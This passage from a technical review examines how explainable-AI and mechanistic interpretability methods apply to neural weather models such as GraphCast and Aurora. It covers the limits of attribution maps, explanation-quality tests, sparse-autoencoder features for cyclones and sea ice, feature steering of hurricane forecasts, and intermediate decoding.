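A network can forecast three variables almost perfectly with the wrong derivatives, so good forecast scores cannot establish that a global model such as GraphCast has the right derivatives. The three-variable result does not show how large the problem is in global models. Higgs and colleagues call their system a best case and note that nobody has tested whether the same gap appears in operational models.

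There is some reason to expect a larger gap in GraphCast than in Higgs's network. Higgs's network learned a system described by three numbers from about 128,000 states, while GraphCast learned one described by 236 million numbers from about 57,000. Temperatures at neighbouring points and levels rise and fall together, so a vast number of possible changes to the atmosphere never occur in ERA5. A wind disturbance at a single grid point is one of them, and GraphCast responded to it unphysically. But many of forecasters' questions concern broad patterns that do vary in the record, and the training data constrain the model's response to these much better.

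The way developers train weather models may add to the problem. Late in training, GraphCast forecasts from its own slightly wrong output, and the loss compares the result with what followed the true state. To some extent this trains the network to damp the error, even when the real atmosphere might have amplified it. Kang and colleagues can avoid this because they can restart their simulator from the disturbed state and compare the forecast with that run. ERA5 contains only one history of the atmosphere, so it can't show how the weather would have developed if the jet stream had been slightly stronger on 1 January 2022.

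A physics-based model can be restarted in this way. Researchers could train a network of GraphCast's design on a long simulation from a weather model that has an adjoint, and then compare the network's sensitivities with that adjoint. As in the convection experiment, a mismatch could be attributed to what the network had learned. In a related study of a small system, *Jacobian-Enforced Neural Networks (JENN) for Improved Data Assimilation Consistency in Dynamical Models* (Tian, 2024), adding the true derivatives to the training made a network more suitable for data assimilation. The full matrix of derivatives for a global model would be far too large to store, so applying this training to weather would require sampling the matrix, for instance by matching the adjoint for a few forecast targets at a time.

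## Why can an attribution fail to show a real physical mechanism?

An attribution map can mislead even when the network has learned the right physics, and it can look convincing when the network has not. One cause is that atmospheric variables are so closely linked that the usual calculations run the network on physically impossible weather. Researchers can also make the problem worse in the way they test, average and interpret the maps.

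### Weather that cannot occur

Suppose the air between the 850 and 500 hPa surfaces is 10 degrees warmer than normal. Hydrostatic balance then makes the layer about 155 metres thicker. Calculating Shapley values involves running the network with the extra thickness but without the extra warmth, a combination that cannot occur in the real atmosphere. Such states are almost absent from the training data, so the network's output for them is close to a guess, but it still counts towards the Shapley values.

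Two toy heat indices show how much this can matter. T is the layer's extra warmth in degrees and h its extra thickness in metres:

f = 2T
g = 2T + 0.2(h − 15.5T) = 0.2h − 1.1T

In real weather h equals 15.5T, so the bracket is zero and both indices give 20 points on this day. No one could distinguish them from past weather records. With normal weather as the baseline, temperature gets all 20 points in f. In g, thickness gets +31 and temperature gets −11, so a map of the temperature scores would show warm air making the day cooler. Integrated gradients give the same scores. Their path from the baseline runs through balanced states here, but each derivative along it still measures the effect of changing one variable alone.

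The best remedy so far is to score linked variables as a group, which Higgs and colleagues recommend for strongly correlated inputs. Temperature and thickness together get 20 points in both indices. A group score can't show which of the two variables the network used, but neither can the training data.

Removing linked inputs is another option when there are few of them. Higgs and colleagues report that Hunt and Turner (2024), studying monsoon low-pressure systems, dropped predictors until no two had a correlation of 0.5 or more. That would not work for GraphCast, where nearly every input is closely correlated with its neighbours. Nobody has measured how badly impossible states distort attributions in a realistic weather model, although early experiments on synthetic data suggest that the effect is significant.

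Discarding inputs can also create false confidence about the mechanism. In a network that forecasts fine-particle pollution, a small subset of the inputs carried about 80% of the relevance, and a network retrained on that subset was about as accurate as the original. The subset is therefore enough for a good forecast, but the real driver could still be among the discarded inputs if a retained input rises and falls with it.

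### Testing explanations on impossible weather

Because the true explanation is usually unknown, researchers often score explanation methods on properties that a good explanation should have. In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) scored methods this way on networks that predict the decade from a map of one year's average temperature. The maps came from 40 simulations of 1920–2080 by a single climate model.

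One of these properties is faithfulness. The test replaces some of the input and checks whether the prediction changes as much as the explanation implies. In one version, it picks many random groups S of grid cells and calculates the correlation between two quantities:

Σ Aᵢ over the cells in S, and f(x) − f(x with S replaced)

Bommer and colleagues rescaled every result so that a random map scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Input times gradient, integrated gradients and the basic rule of relevance propagation did best, with scores of up to about 0.6. Saliency and its smoothed variants did worse, and scored below zero in the correlation version of the test. The test measures how much each input contributes to the output, while saliency measures how sensitive the output is to each input, so a low score doesn't mean saliency is wrong about the network.

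The test also has the same flaw as the explanations it is used to check. The scores for the toy index g would pass perfectly, because resetting the thickness alone lowers g by exactly 31. The attribution and the test agree because both rely on the network's response to the same impossible layer of air. Higgs and colleagues suggest altering physically coherent groups of variables instead. For a storm forecast, a researcher could replace an entire low, including its winds, heights and temperatures, with the weather at the same place in another ensemble member.

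Robustness tests reward explanations that barely change when the input barely changes. One common measure is the largest value of

‖A(x) − A(x + δ)‖ / ‖δ‖

over small disturbances δ. This is a fair demand for annual averages, and every method in Bommer's comparison met it about equally well, scoring between 0.85 and 0.93 for the simpler of the two networks. It is a poor demand for thunderstorms. Suppose rain stays at zero until humidity reaches a threshold, then increases by 5 millimetres for each extra gram of vapour. The correct sensitivity is 0 just below the threshold and 5 just above it. An explanation that gave 2.5 on both sides would be perfectly robust and wrong everywhere. Where an adjoint exists, researchers could check whether the explanation changes as much as the adjoint's sensitivities do.

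A third test avoids these problems because it doesn't change the input weather data. It scrambles the network's parameters, one layer at a time, and measures the rank correlation between the maps from before and after. If a map hardly changes, it can't show much of what the network learned in training. Saliency and its variants did best on this test, and the attribution methods did worse. One likely reason is that most attributions multiply by the input, so the day's temperature pattern appears in the map whatever the network computes.

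Bommer and colleagues also found that Deep SHAP and relevance propagation gave opposite signs in some areas when explaining the same prediction for 2068. Both methods in effect used a baseline of zero, so the choice of baseline can't account for the conflict.

### Maps that move when the input changes slightly

Raw gradients of deep networks often look speckled. A popular cure, SmoothGrad, adds random noise ε to the input N times and averages the resulting gradients:

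A = (1/N) Σ ∇f(x + εᵢ)

This works if noise makes each point on the map flicker around a fixed value. It works badly if noise moves the whole pattern.

Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, found that adding noise can move the pattern in an attribution map. They used a network that forecasts weather over France in hourly steps on a 2.5-kilometre grid, and mapped how its rain forecast for Paris depended on the eastward wind at 250 hPa. Noise that made the forecast less than 1% worse shifted the centre of the map by 10–15 kilometres on average. For a forecast five steps ahead, the shift reached about 115 kilometres.

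They attribute the shift to common types of network layer. Max pooling, for example, keeps only the largest value in each small window and sends the gradient back only to the cell that held it. If two neighbouring cells hold 5.0 and 4.9, a little noise can swap their order, and the gradient jumps from one cell to the other. Attention layers can switch between locations in a similar way. An autoregressive forecast passes the gradient through the same layers at every step, so the jumps accumulate.

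Averaging then blurs the result. If one noisy copy gives a peak 100 kilometres west of Paris and another gives a peak 130 kilometres west, their average has two peaks of half the height. WassersteinGrad instead looks for the map μ that is cheapest to rearrange into all the others:

μ* = argmin Σ W₂²(μ, μᵢ)

Each μᵢ is one noisy map, with its signs removed and its total scaled to 1. W₂² measures the least movement needed to turn one map into another, where each piece moved counts as its size times the square of the distance it moves. For the two peaks, (p − 100)² + (p − 130)² is smallest at p = 115, so the result is a single full peak 115 kilometres west of Paris. A second version multiplies this map by the original gradient to restore the signs.

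On 100 cases of heavy rain over Paris, WassersteinGrad's maps were far steadier than SmoothGrad's, with one measure of how much the pattern changes about 21 times lower for one-hour forecasts. At five hours, WassersteinGrad's faithfulness score was hardly better, at 0.762 against 0.757, with an uncertainty of about 0.016 on each score.

A steadier map is not necessarily more accurate. If the forecast depended on the wind over Brittany for half the noisy copies and on the wind over the Pyrenees for the other half, the method would place the peak somewhere in between, at a location that affected none of the forecasts. Each shifted gradient is still a correct derivative for its own noisy input, so the shifts may be a real feature of the network that the consensus map hides.

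The noise is also a problem because it doesn't resemble the variation in a real jet stream. Its standard deviation was a fifth of the field's range, so on a day when the wind varied between 10 and 60 metres per second, the method would add errors of about 10 metres per second, independently at points 2.5 kilometres apart. Essafouri and colleagues propose physically informed noise as a next step, and an obvious source would be the slightly different starting states that weather centres already use for ensemble forecasts. Showing a few of the individual maps beside the consensus would reveal whether they highlight slightly shifted versions of the same area or different places.

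### Opposing effects that disappear in a total

Attribution maps for a global model are so large that researchers usually summarise them, and a summary can hide the physical mechanism. In the maps for cyclone Xynthia, moisture had opposite effects inside the filament and beside it. Suppose the scores add up to +6 inside and −5 beside it. The total is +1, which makes moisture in the region look almost irrelevant. Adding the sizes gives 11, which reflects how much moisture mattered but hides the contrast that drove the storm. Reporting +6 and −5 separately would preserve that contrast with only one more number.

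Dropping signs can also make different quantities look more alike. In the Lorenz experiments by Higgs and colleagues, the signed scores from saliency had almost no correlation with those from input times gradient and relevance propagation (between −0.08 and 0.02). The correlation rose to as much as 0.35 when they compared only the sizes of the scores. They advise looking at the full signed scores before adding them up over a physical feature, such as a weather front, rather than an arbitrary box.

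An attribution for a single forecast target also leaves out information about the rest of the forecast. Higgs and colleagues therefore suggest calculating the leading singular vectors of the network's derivative matrix, which are the small changes to the starting weather that grow most across the whole forecast. Physics-based forecasters have long used singular vectors to study predictability, so the network's could be compared with theirs.

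### Experts who see what they expect

Most attribution studies in the Earth sciences rely on an expert to separate physical signals from artefacts. For example, in *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) designed explanations for a Korean network that forecasts rain up to six hours ahead. They consulted outside experts about attribution maps made with integrated gradients.

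For a monsoon front, the highest scores lay along the edge of the radar's range, probably because the rain was moving in from beyond it. The study treats this map as an artefact. In another case, the map highlighted the Taebaek mountains, where moist air from the seas on either side of Korea was converging and rising, and the study counts this as agreement with the weather.

But the network's only inputs are an hour of radar images, the position of each point and the date. Without wind or humidity data, it could not have followed the moist air, though it may have learned that rain tends to develop over those mountains. The map that looked like an artefact may also have been accurate, because a network forecasting rain that arrives from outside the radar's range has little information to use except what is happening at the edge of that range.

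Some formal tests build in the same bias. Bommer and colleagues also measured localisation, the share of a map's highest scores that fall in a region the researchers chose in advance. They chose the North Atlantic, where their climate simulations contain a well-known patch of cooling, and which an earlier study had already identified using relevance propagation. For the simpler of their two networks, the alpha-1-beta-0 rule had the best localisation scores but the worst scores when they scrambled the network's parameters. The maps that best matched expectations therefore depended least on what the network had learned. All the localisation scores were low, so this result is tentative.

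Researchers could check expert judgments with a blind comparison. They would ask experts to draw the pattern they expect before seeing any attribution map, then show them maps from the trained network and from a scrambled copy without saying which is which. If the experts find both equally convincing, their approval is not evidence of what the network learned in training.

### What the network uses and what causes the weather

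Even a faithful attribution describes the network, not the atmosphere. The Korean network takes the date as an input, and heavy rain in Korea often falls along a stationary front in early summer. The network could therefore forecast more rain partly because the date is in early July. An attribution that credited the date would be correct about the network, although the date does not cause rain. In a year when the front arrived late, the forecast would be worse. *Explainable AI needs formal notions* (2024) describes this general problem, known as confounding.

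Several mechanisms can produce the same attribution map. High scores over the Taebaek mountains could mean that the network has learned how rain develops on slopes, that it has learned only that rain is common at that latitude and longitude, or that it is moving existing rain further in the same direction. More attribution maps of the original case would not distinguish these explanations, but moving the whole rain pattern 100 kilometres out to sea and running the forecast again could.

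Interactions between inputs make it harder for an attribution to show a physical mechanism. Higgs and colleagues cite Silva and Keller (2024) for the point that models of the Earth system have to represent coupled processes that interact nonlinearly, with complex dependencies in space and time. An attribution reduces all of this to one number per input. For the moisture flux, wind and humidity each get a share, but the shares don't show that the two are multiplied, which someone trying to understand the process needs to know.

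Similar past cases are an alternative that forecasters find easier to use. In the interface study, Korean users preferred intuitive explanations to those produced by explanation algorithms. *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool, developed with Korea's weather agency, that retrieves the three past rainfall cases whose internal representations in the network are closest to today's. It also lists the five most likely rainfall types, such as a stationary front or an isolated thunderstorm, with their probabilities. The rainfall-type labels come from reports forecasters wrote after the events.

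A forecaster can judge a similar past case much more easily than a coloured map of derivatives, and can look up how it turned out. But the tool's rainfall labels were right only about 77% of the time, and it labelled some radar errors as convective rain with nearly 100% certainty. These errors came from the bright band, a layer where melting snow reflects radar strongly and looks like heavy rain. The team reasonably presents this as a way for engineers to find faults, but a forecaster without that knowledge would see a confident, wrong explanation.

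Similar cases do not reveal causes either, because the network may match two storms when their radar images look alike, even if different processes produced the storms. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a tool based only on radar cannot address causal mechanisms that involve other variables, and they suggest adding measures such as atmospheric instability and wind convergence.

### What would make a claim convincing

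Suppose a network takes wind and humidity as inputs and forecasts heavy rain on Korea's east coast. Someone claims it can do this because it has learned that easterly winds push moist sea air up the mountains. An attribution map with high scores for humidity over the sea to the east would fit that claim, but it would also fit several other explanations.

The researchers should first write down what the claim predicts. Extra humidity offshore should increase the rain when the wind is easterly and have little effect when it is westerly. Predicting only the sign of an effect is a weak test, because in the Lorenz experiments signs matched even the wrong kind of reference roughly 70% of the time. At that rate, five independent sign predictions would all come true by luck about 17% of the time, so the predictions should also cover the sizes of effects and places where no effect is expected.

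Researchers should then change the wind in the network's input from easterly to westerly, adjusting the pressure surfaces to match so that the new state is physically possible. The predicted rain on the eastern slopes should decrease. An equally large change over a region that does not feed the rain should make little difference. Researchers can also intervene on a network's internal state, as they have begun to do with physics simulations.

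A control network can show whether the same attribution map would appear without the mechanism. A scrambled copy of the original network is easy to make, but it is a weak control because it cannot forecast anything. A much better control would be a network of the same design, trained on records in which the humidity maps come from randomly chosen days in the same season. It could learn where and when rain usually falls, but not how the humidity on a given day affects it. If its attribution map also highlighted the sea to the east, the original map would not be evidence for the mechanism.

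Finally, the researchers need a physical reference to judge the size of the response. They could make the same changes in a physics-based model and compare the rainfall. Two or three such models would be better than one, because they rely on tuned formulas for rain. A fair standard would be that the network differs from them no more than they differ from one another.

The convection experiment by Chen and colleagues came closest to meeting these conditions because it combined a true adjoint with direct disturbances of four networks. For a global weather model, the interventions would take minutes of computing and the physics-based runs perhaps a few hours. Training the control network would take the most computing, so it would be sensible to start with a regional model.

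## Do the networks contain internal representations of weather systems?

GraphCast contains at least one internal representation of a weather system. A signal halfway through the network switches on where there is a tropical cyclone and stays at zero almost everywhere else. When researchers strengthened the signal during a forecast, the forecast hurricane became stronger too. This kind of evidence can reveal what happens between a forecast's inputs and its output, which attribution maps leave out. It is much harder to tell whether the signal is part of a calculation that resembles how a cyclone works or only marks where one is.

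### Splitting a hidden state into features

Each node of GraphCast's mesh holds 512 numbers, the activations of 512 neurons, and every message-passing layer updates them. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated patterns, probably because the network has to distinguish more than 512 patterns and so stores them as overlapping combinations of neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this overlap. It rewrites the 512 numbers at a node, v, as a sum of a few entries from a much larger dictionary:

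v ≈ α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α₄₀₉₆w₄₀₉₆ + b

Each w is a dictionary entry, which is itself a list of 512 numbers, and b is a constant offset. Each α gives the strength of one entry at that node. Researchers call the entries internal features, or just features. The strengths come from

α = TopK(W(v − b))

where W is a learned matrix and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the dictionary, W and b to make the squared difference between v and the sum as small as possible.

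Suppose a node had only two neurons, and the dictionary had the entries (0.6, 0.8) for a cyclone, (0, 1) for sea ice and (1, 0) for hot desert. The second neuron is high for both cyclones and sea ice, so its value alone doesn't distinguish them. The state (1.2, 1.6) is exactly twice the cyclone entry, but it is also 1.2 times hot desert plus 1.6 times sea ice. If the autoencoder may use only one entry, only the cyclone entry can reproduce the state exactly. The method therefore assumes that only a few patterns are present at any one place.

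MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden states of GraphCast's layer 8. They ran the model one six-hour step forward from ERA5 states taken every six hours from 1979 to 2019, which gave 2.39 billion hidden states per layer. They tried several dictionary sizes, and most of their results come from a dictionary of 4,096 features with 32 active at each node. Allowing more active features reduced the reconstruction error but made the description less sparse. The training used no weather labels, so they had to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

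### Cyclones, rain belts and sea ice

Many of the features follow a daily or yearly cycle. One is active in dry regions in the early morning, another tracks the belt of heavy rain near the equator, and a third is active over rainforests during the day.

Two features rise and fall with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice. GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that it infers the ice from other variables, though they stress that they have shown only a correlation. This is possible because winter air is much colder over ice than over open water, and GraphCast receives near-surface temperature. But sea ice also follows the calendar closely, and GraphCast receives the time of year, so a feature that responded only to the polar season would show nearly the same pattern. A better test would subtract the average seasonal cycle from both the feature's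 activity and the ice extent, because the feature would then have to match unusual years such as 2012, when Arctic ice shrank to a record low.

For cyclones there was a firmer reference, a public dataset in which people had outlined extreme weather on maps. For each feature, MacMillan and Ouellette trained a probe, a simple formula that converts the feature's strength at a node into a probability that the node lies in a cyclone. They scored the probes on 2019–2021 with

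F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of flagged nodes that are in a cyclone, and R is the share of cyclone nodes that the probe flags. The best feature scored 0.48, so if P and R are similar, each is about one half. Its activity followed individual storms, including Hurricane Ida in 2021 and Typhoon Hagibis in 2019. The best single neuron scored 0.01, which MacMillan and Ouellette describe as essentially random.

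That description is too negative about the neurons, because there are about 10,000 other nodes for every cyclone node. A neuron that was high at 90% of cyclone nodes and only 1% of the others would produce about 100 false alarms for every 0.9 hits, giving an F1 of about 0.02. The probes' training made this worse by giving the few cyclone nodes as much total weight as all the others, so false alarms were penalized only lightly. A sparse feature avoids most false alarms because it is zero at most nodes. The cyclone feature is a much cleaner marker than any neuron, but some neurons may still respond strongly to cyclones.

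For atmospheric rivers the autoencoders helped much less. The best single neuron scored 0.30, better than one of the autoencoders, probably because these rivers consist largely of water vapour, which GraphCast receives directly. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mathai, Higgins and colleagues (2026) found GraphCast features that follow the intensity of atmospheric rivers and persist through the network's layers. No feature scored above 0.1 for blocking, in which a stationary high diverts the usual westerly flow for days. This is not very surprising, since meteorologists define blocking partly by how long it lasts and GraphCast receives only two states six hours apart.

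### Features that come from the data or the mesh

MacMillan and Ouellette also trained an autoencoder on a GraphCast whose parameters were still random. Its features had daily and seasonal rhythms too, because the inputs have these rhythms and even random calculations preserve them. A feature that follows the seasons therefore does not show that training taught the network anything. The most active features of the untrained network mostly marked fixed regions, while those of the trained network looked much more like weather.

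That comparison was made by eye. A cyclone score for the untrained network would be a stricter control, because a hurricane's low pressure and strong winds stand out in the inputs, and random calculations might preserve them too. Research on language models gives some reason for concern. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which features from randomly initialised models still received plausible interpretations.

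Some features are active at the same mesh nodes whatever the weather, probably because the nodes left over from the coarser meshes have more and longer connections than the rest. Gu and Last (2026) used the same dictionary in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* and found six such features by rotating the input weather around the globe by five different angles and checking which features stayed on the same nodes every time.

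Setting one of these six to zero raised the 48-hour forecast error in 500 hPa height by 1.5 metres, or 19%, averaged over six start dates in 2020. Removing a comparison feature of similar coverage made almost no difference. GraphCast's skill therefore depends partly on something with no meteorological meaning, and checking only the features that look physical would miss this. However, many of the mesh features mattered far less. A feature that barely changes with the weather carries little information about any particular day, and the later layers were trained with it always present. Replacing it with its average value would show whether GraphCast needs the feature's variation or only its constant value.

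### Signals that were already in the input

Researchers can also train a probe on the whole hidden state, without an autoencoder. *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder* (Richards and Balan, 2025) did this for the first stage of Aurora, which turns the weather into hidden states before any forecasting happens. The probe distinguished land from sea with 99.9% accuracy. A shorter follow-up, *Latent Representations of Land–Sea Boundaries and Extreme Temperature in Aurora's Encoder* (Richards and Balan, 2026), left the longitudes of East Asia and Australia out of the probe's training and got almost the same accuracy, with most errors along coastlines, so the probe had not just memorised the map. But Aurora receives a land–sea mask as an input, so the probe recovered information that the designers had supplied.

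The results for extreme heat in Europe have the same limitation, since temperature is an input too. The 2025 probe found 95% of cases above the 75th percentile but only 80% of those above the 99th. Its accuracy at the 99th-percentile threshold was 99%, but the other scores imply that only about 3% of the cases were extreme, so a probe that always answered "no" would have been right about 97% of the time. Richards and Balan conclude that Aurora's encoder is limited in how well it represents rare extremes. The fault may instead lie with the probe, which was trained on only ten states from less than three days of July 2024, with the fewest examples for the rarest heat.

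Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026), in *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, looked deeper inside a small version of Aurora for the directions in which the hidden states vary most. The main direction followed the seasons and accounted for 24% of the variation, while the hidden states for 17 stormy days and 30 calm days over the United States overlapped. This is compatible with the cyclone feature in GraphCast. Kasteleyn and Lucic summarised the whole country in a few averages per hidden number, which dilutes a local storm, and a method that looks for the largest variation tends to miss something as small and rare as a cyclone.

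They also applied relevance propagation to the Great Storm of 1987. Hiding the most relevant 1% of the inputs in the North Atlantic sector changed the pressure forecast 3.3 times as much as hiding a random 1%. Random points mostly fall outside the storm, so a stricter test would compare against random points within it.

Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, used the same kind of analysis on a coarser version of GraphCast. In the final layer, the main direction of variation was negative to the west of each mid-latitude trough and positive to the east. Troughs usually move east, so heights rise to their west and fall to their east, and GraphCast outputs this change over six hours. The pattern may therefore be the forecast itself, nearly ready for the decoder. Another direction followed tropical humidity, which is again an input.

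### Making Hurricane Ida stronger

A probe shows that information is present in the network, but later layers might ignore it. To test whether they use the cyclone feature, MacMillan and Ouellette multiplied its strength α by 1 + γ in layer 8, at every node and every forecast step. They left the other features alone and kept the part of v that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The edit therefore comes to

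v′ = v + γαw

where w is the dictionary entry for cyclones. Nothing changes where the feature is inactive.

The ten-day forecasts started from 28 August 2021, as Ida began to intensify rapidly towards Category 4, and used changes of up to 50% in either direction. Ida became steadily stronger as γ rose and weaker as it fell. Its track stayed roughly the same, and the storm still died out over land. Other cyclones responded in a similar way. The 50% increase produced a runaway, unphysical storm. The edit compounds because a stronger storm activates the feature more strongly at the next step, and the multiplication then applies to a larger number.

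For the other changes, the forecasts largely satisfied mass continuity and hydrostatic balance. At moderate values of γ, the wind around the eye stayed close to the speed that gradient-wind balance implies for the pressure. This is a demanding test because an edit that raised only the wind would have broken that balance.

The balance may not come from the feature, though. Eight more layers and the decoder process the edited state, and they were trained only on nearly balanced weather. Language models can partly compensate for damage to one of their components, an effect researchers call self-repair, and MacMillan and Ouellette leave open whether GraphCast does something similar. Testing edits of the same size in random directions would help to settle this. If the resulting forecasts were just as well balanced, the balance would come from the later layers.

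### Strengthening storms that GraphCast makes too weak

Gu and Last took this further with seven rapidly intensifying cyclones. They picked one feature associated with rising air, a sign of convection, and one associated with low-level vorticity, the spin of the air near the surface. These labels are statistical. A feature counts as a convection feature if air is rising unusually fast, on average, where it is active. Within 1,500 kilometres of each storm they changed the feature's strength to

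α′ = α + (s − 1) · max(α − α₀, 0)

where α₀ is its usual strength at that place and season without a storm. Setting s to 0 removes the storm's excess, and values above 1 amplify it.

Removing the excess reduced the storms' deepening by a median of 2.5 hPa for the convection feature and 3.0 hPa for the vorticity feature. The same edit to comparison features that are active about as often worldwide changed the deepening by less than 0.1 hPa. This control is weak because the comparison features had only about 2% of the activity of the convection features inside the storms, so the formula had almost nothing to remove. Edits of equal size in random directions are a fairer control, but Gu and Last ran those only for a group of three convection features.

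Amplifying the features brought the storms' central pressure closer to ERA5. With the best s for each storm, the convection feature cut the error by a median of 51%, but a forecaster would not know the best s in advance. Gu and Last therefore also chose s for each storm using the other six. They compared this with a simple correction that adds the average error of the other six storms to the forecast pressure. The table gives the errors in hPa.

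| Storm | Unmodified | Convection feature | Vorticity feature | Simple correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida (2021) | 8.9 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Michael (2018) | 6.4 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Haishen (2020) | 4.9 | 12.9 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Goni (2020) | 4.7 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Haiyan (2013) | 1.8 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Patricia (2015) | 6.6 | 6.5 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Wilma (2005) | 11.4 | 9.7 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
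| Median | 6.4 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

Without hindsight, the convection feature made the typical forecast worse because it made Haishen and Haiyan far too deep. The vorticity feature helped every storm, but the simple correction did about as well without changing the network. However, the correction changes only one reported number, while the edit changes the whole storm as it develops. Neither result shows better forecasts of real storms, because ERA5's lowest pressures for these seven storms are more than 40 hPa too high.

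The vorticity result gives some indication of why GraphCast's storms are weak. If scaling one feature can supply most of the missing depth, at least relative to ERA5, the network can still produce a deeper storm.

### Do different autoencoders find the same features?

All these edits used one dictionary from one training run, and another run might have learned different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same language model and data, changing only the random starting values. With 131,000 dictionary entries, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. The TopK type, which MacMillan and Ouellette used, varied more between runs than an older type.

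Gerasimov and colleagues got a milder result from 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. An average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of the hidden states, while each unstable feature contributed little. Together, though, the unstable features covered much the same region of the hidden space in every run. Different runs may have found different axes for the same region, just as the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) describe the same plane as (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). *Sparse Transformer* (2026) points out that without knowing the true features, nobody can tell whether a particular axis is genuine or an artefact of the reconstruction.

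Liu and colleagues ran the equivalent check on GraphCast. They trained five autoencoders at each of the 16 layers and compared their features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. At layer 8, all five autoencoders had a feature that marked cyclones, with a typical F1 between 0.35 and 0.51, so finding one did not depend on a lucky run. But its lead over the next best feature varied, from large in one run to almost nothing in another.

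They also measured how many features share each property of a cyclone, using

N = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total score. N is 1 if a single feature has the whole score and 10 if ten features share it equally. In their main dictionary it was about 18 for the cyclone's position, 60 for the shape of its low pressure and 700 for its intensity. The last figure probably overstates the spread. The intensity score rewards a feature for being close to the cyclone's rescaled intensity at a typical time, and a feature with the same middling strength in every cyclone could manage that without following intensity at all.

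The design of the autoencoder can also affect which weather systems it finds. Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, argues that ordinary autoencoders suit the atmosphere badly because weather has thresholds. His KAN-SAE learns a separate response curve for each feature instead of applying the same simple cut-off to all of them. Tested on SONNY, his own small weather model, the KAN-SAE used 975 of its 1,024 features, compared with 566 for an ordinary autoencoder, but reconstructed the hidden states slightly less well (84.2% of the variation, against 86.6%). One of its features was centred within 2 degrees of the European heatwave of June 2019, while the ordinary autoencoder's best match was 51 degrees away. Both autoencoders found Typhoon Mangkhut.

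That is weak evidence for Cheon's conclusion that nonlinear curves are essential. He used a different rule for each autoencoder to count the features in use. MacMillan and Ouellette also had trouble with unused features in autoencoders like his ordinary one. They largely solved it by switching to TopK and adding a training term that revives unused features, so a TopK autoencoder would have been a fairer comparison. Features also vary so much between runs that another ordinary autoencoder might have found the heatwave. *Tracing the Unlabeled Storm* (2026) provides some evidence against hidden nonlinear codes. In a different atmospheric network, carefully tuned nonlinear probes recovered five weather variables no better than linear ones. Those variables were broad, however, and a network might encode a rare heatwave differently.

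### Does the cyclone feature take part in the physics?

Changing GraphCast's cyclone feature changes the forecast storm, so the feature does more than respond to the presence of a cyclone. The network could still have learned much less than the physics. It might have learned the typical shape of a cyclone, with this feature setting the strength. Increasing the feature would then deepen the low and strengthen the wind in the right proportion, because pressure and wind are related in roughly that way in ERA5's cyclones.

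Ida's decay over land counts against the simplest version of this idea, since GraphCast still combined the amplified feature with its information about the surface. Liu and colleagues also took the feature that best marked cyclones in each layer and compared it with each storm's position at the start of the step and six hours later. Up to layer 7, the features matched the starting position at least as well as the later one. From layer 8 on, they matched the later position better, which would not happen if they only detected present storms. This shows that the network moves the storm, but not how. Some shift is expected, because the decoder has to produce the six-hour forecast from the final layer. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) finds similar gradual refinement in whole weather maps.

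To find out how, researchers would need to know which features affect which others. When Gu and Last doubled the convection features in a forecast of Ida, the total activity of the cyclone feature 48 hours later rose from about 115 to 163. Doubling the vorticity features raised it to 190, and with the true ERA5 weather as input it was 213. These increases don't establish a chain from convection to cyclone inside the network, because all these features are in layer 8 and can't affect one another within the same step. Any influence has to pass through the forecast weather, which becomes the next step's input. A stronger storm in that input would activate the cyclone feature regardless of what had strengthened it.

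Cheon reports a "circuit" for the heatwave feature, made up of two features in an earlier layer whose activity correlates with the heatwave feature's at about 0.90 and −0.90. One is stronger on hot European days and the other on cold ones, so the seasons alone could produce much of both correlations. He did not edit either of these features, but he did edit the heatwave feature, which warmed Europe by up to 1.4 degrees on average. Surface pressure fell at the same time, which he attributes to the shallow low that forms over hot ground. But the blocking high behind a heatwave usually raises surface pressure, so a rise would have looked physical too.

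A better test would begin with a physical cause. Researchers could dry the air feeding a forecast hurricane, which should weaken it, and then repeat the dried-air run while holding the convection feature at its values from the original run. If the storm no longer weakened, the effect of moisture would have to pass through that feature. The storm should still weaken if they instead held an unrelated but equally active feature fixed, and the results should hold with a different dictionary. GraphCast's parameters and the dictionaries from both the Stanford study and Liu's are public, so the test would require no new training.

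## How does a forecast take shape inside the network?

Researchers can read a rough forecast out of GraphCast's hidden state before the first of its 16 message-passing layers runs, and nearly every layer after that makes the forecast more accurate. They see this through intermediate decoding, which turns the whole hidden state back into a weather map after each layer rather than looking for individual features such as the cyclone signal.

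### Decoding a forecast early

The idea comes from work on language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After the last layer, a decoder turns the hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist sent the hidden states from earlier layers straight to the decoder. This "logit lens" shows, for each layer, which token the model would have produced had it stopped there.

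Matthias Beylich, Kirsten Tempest, Tobias Selz and George Craig of LMU Munich adapted the method to weather models in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*. It can work because each layer adds a correction to the same list of numbers:

X(i+1) = X(i) + Fᵢ(X(i))

In GraphCast, the state after any layer therefore has 512 numbers per node, as the decoder expects.

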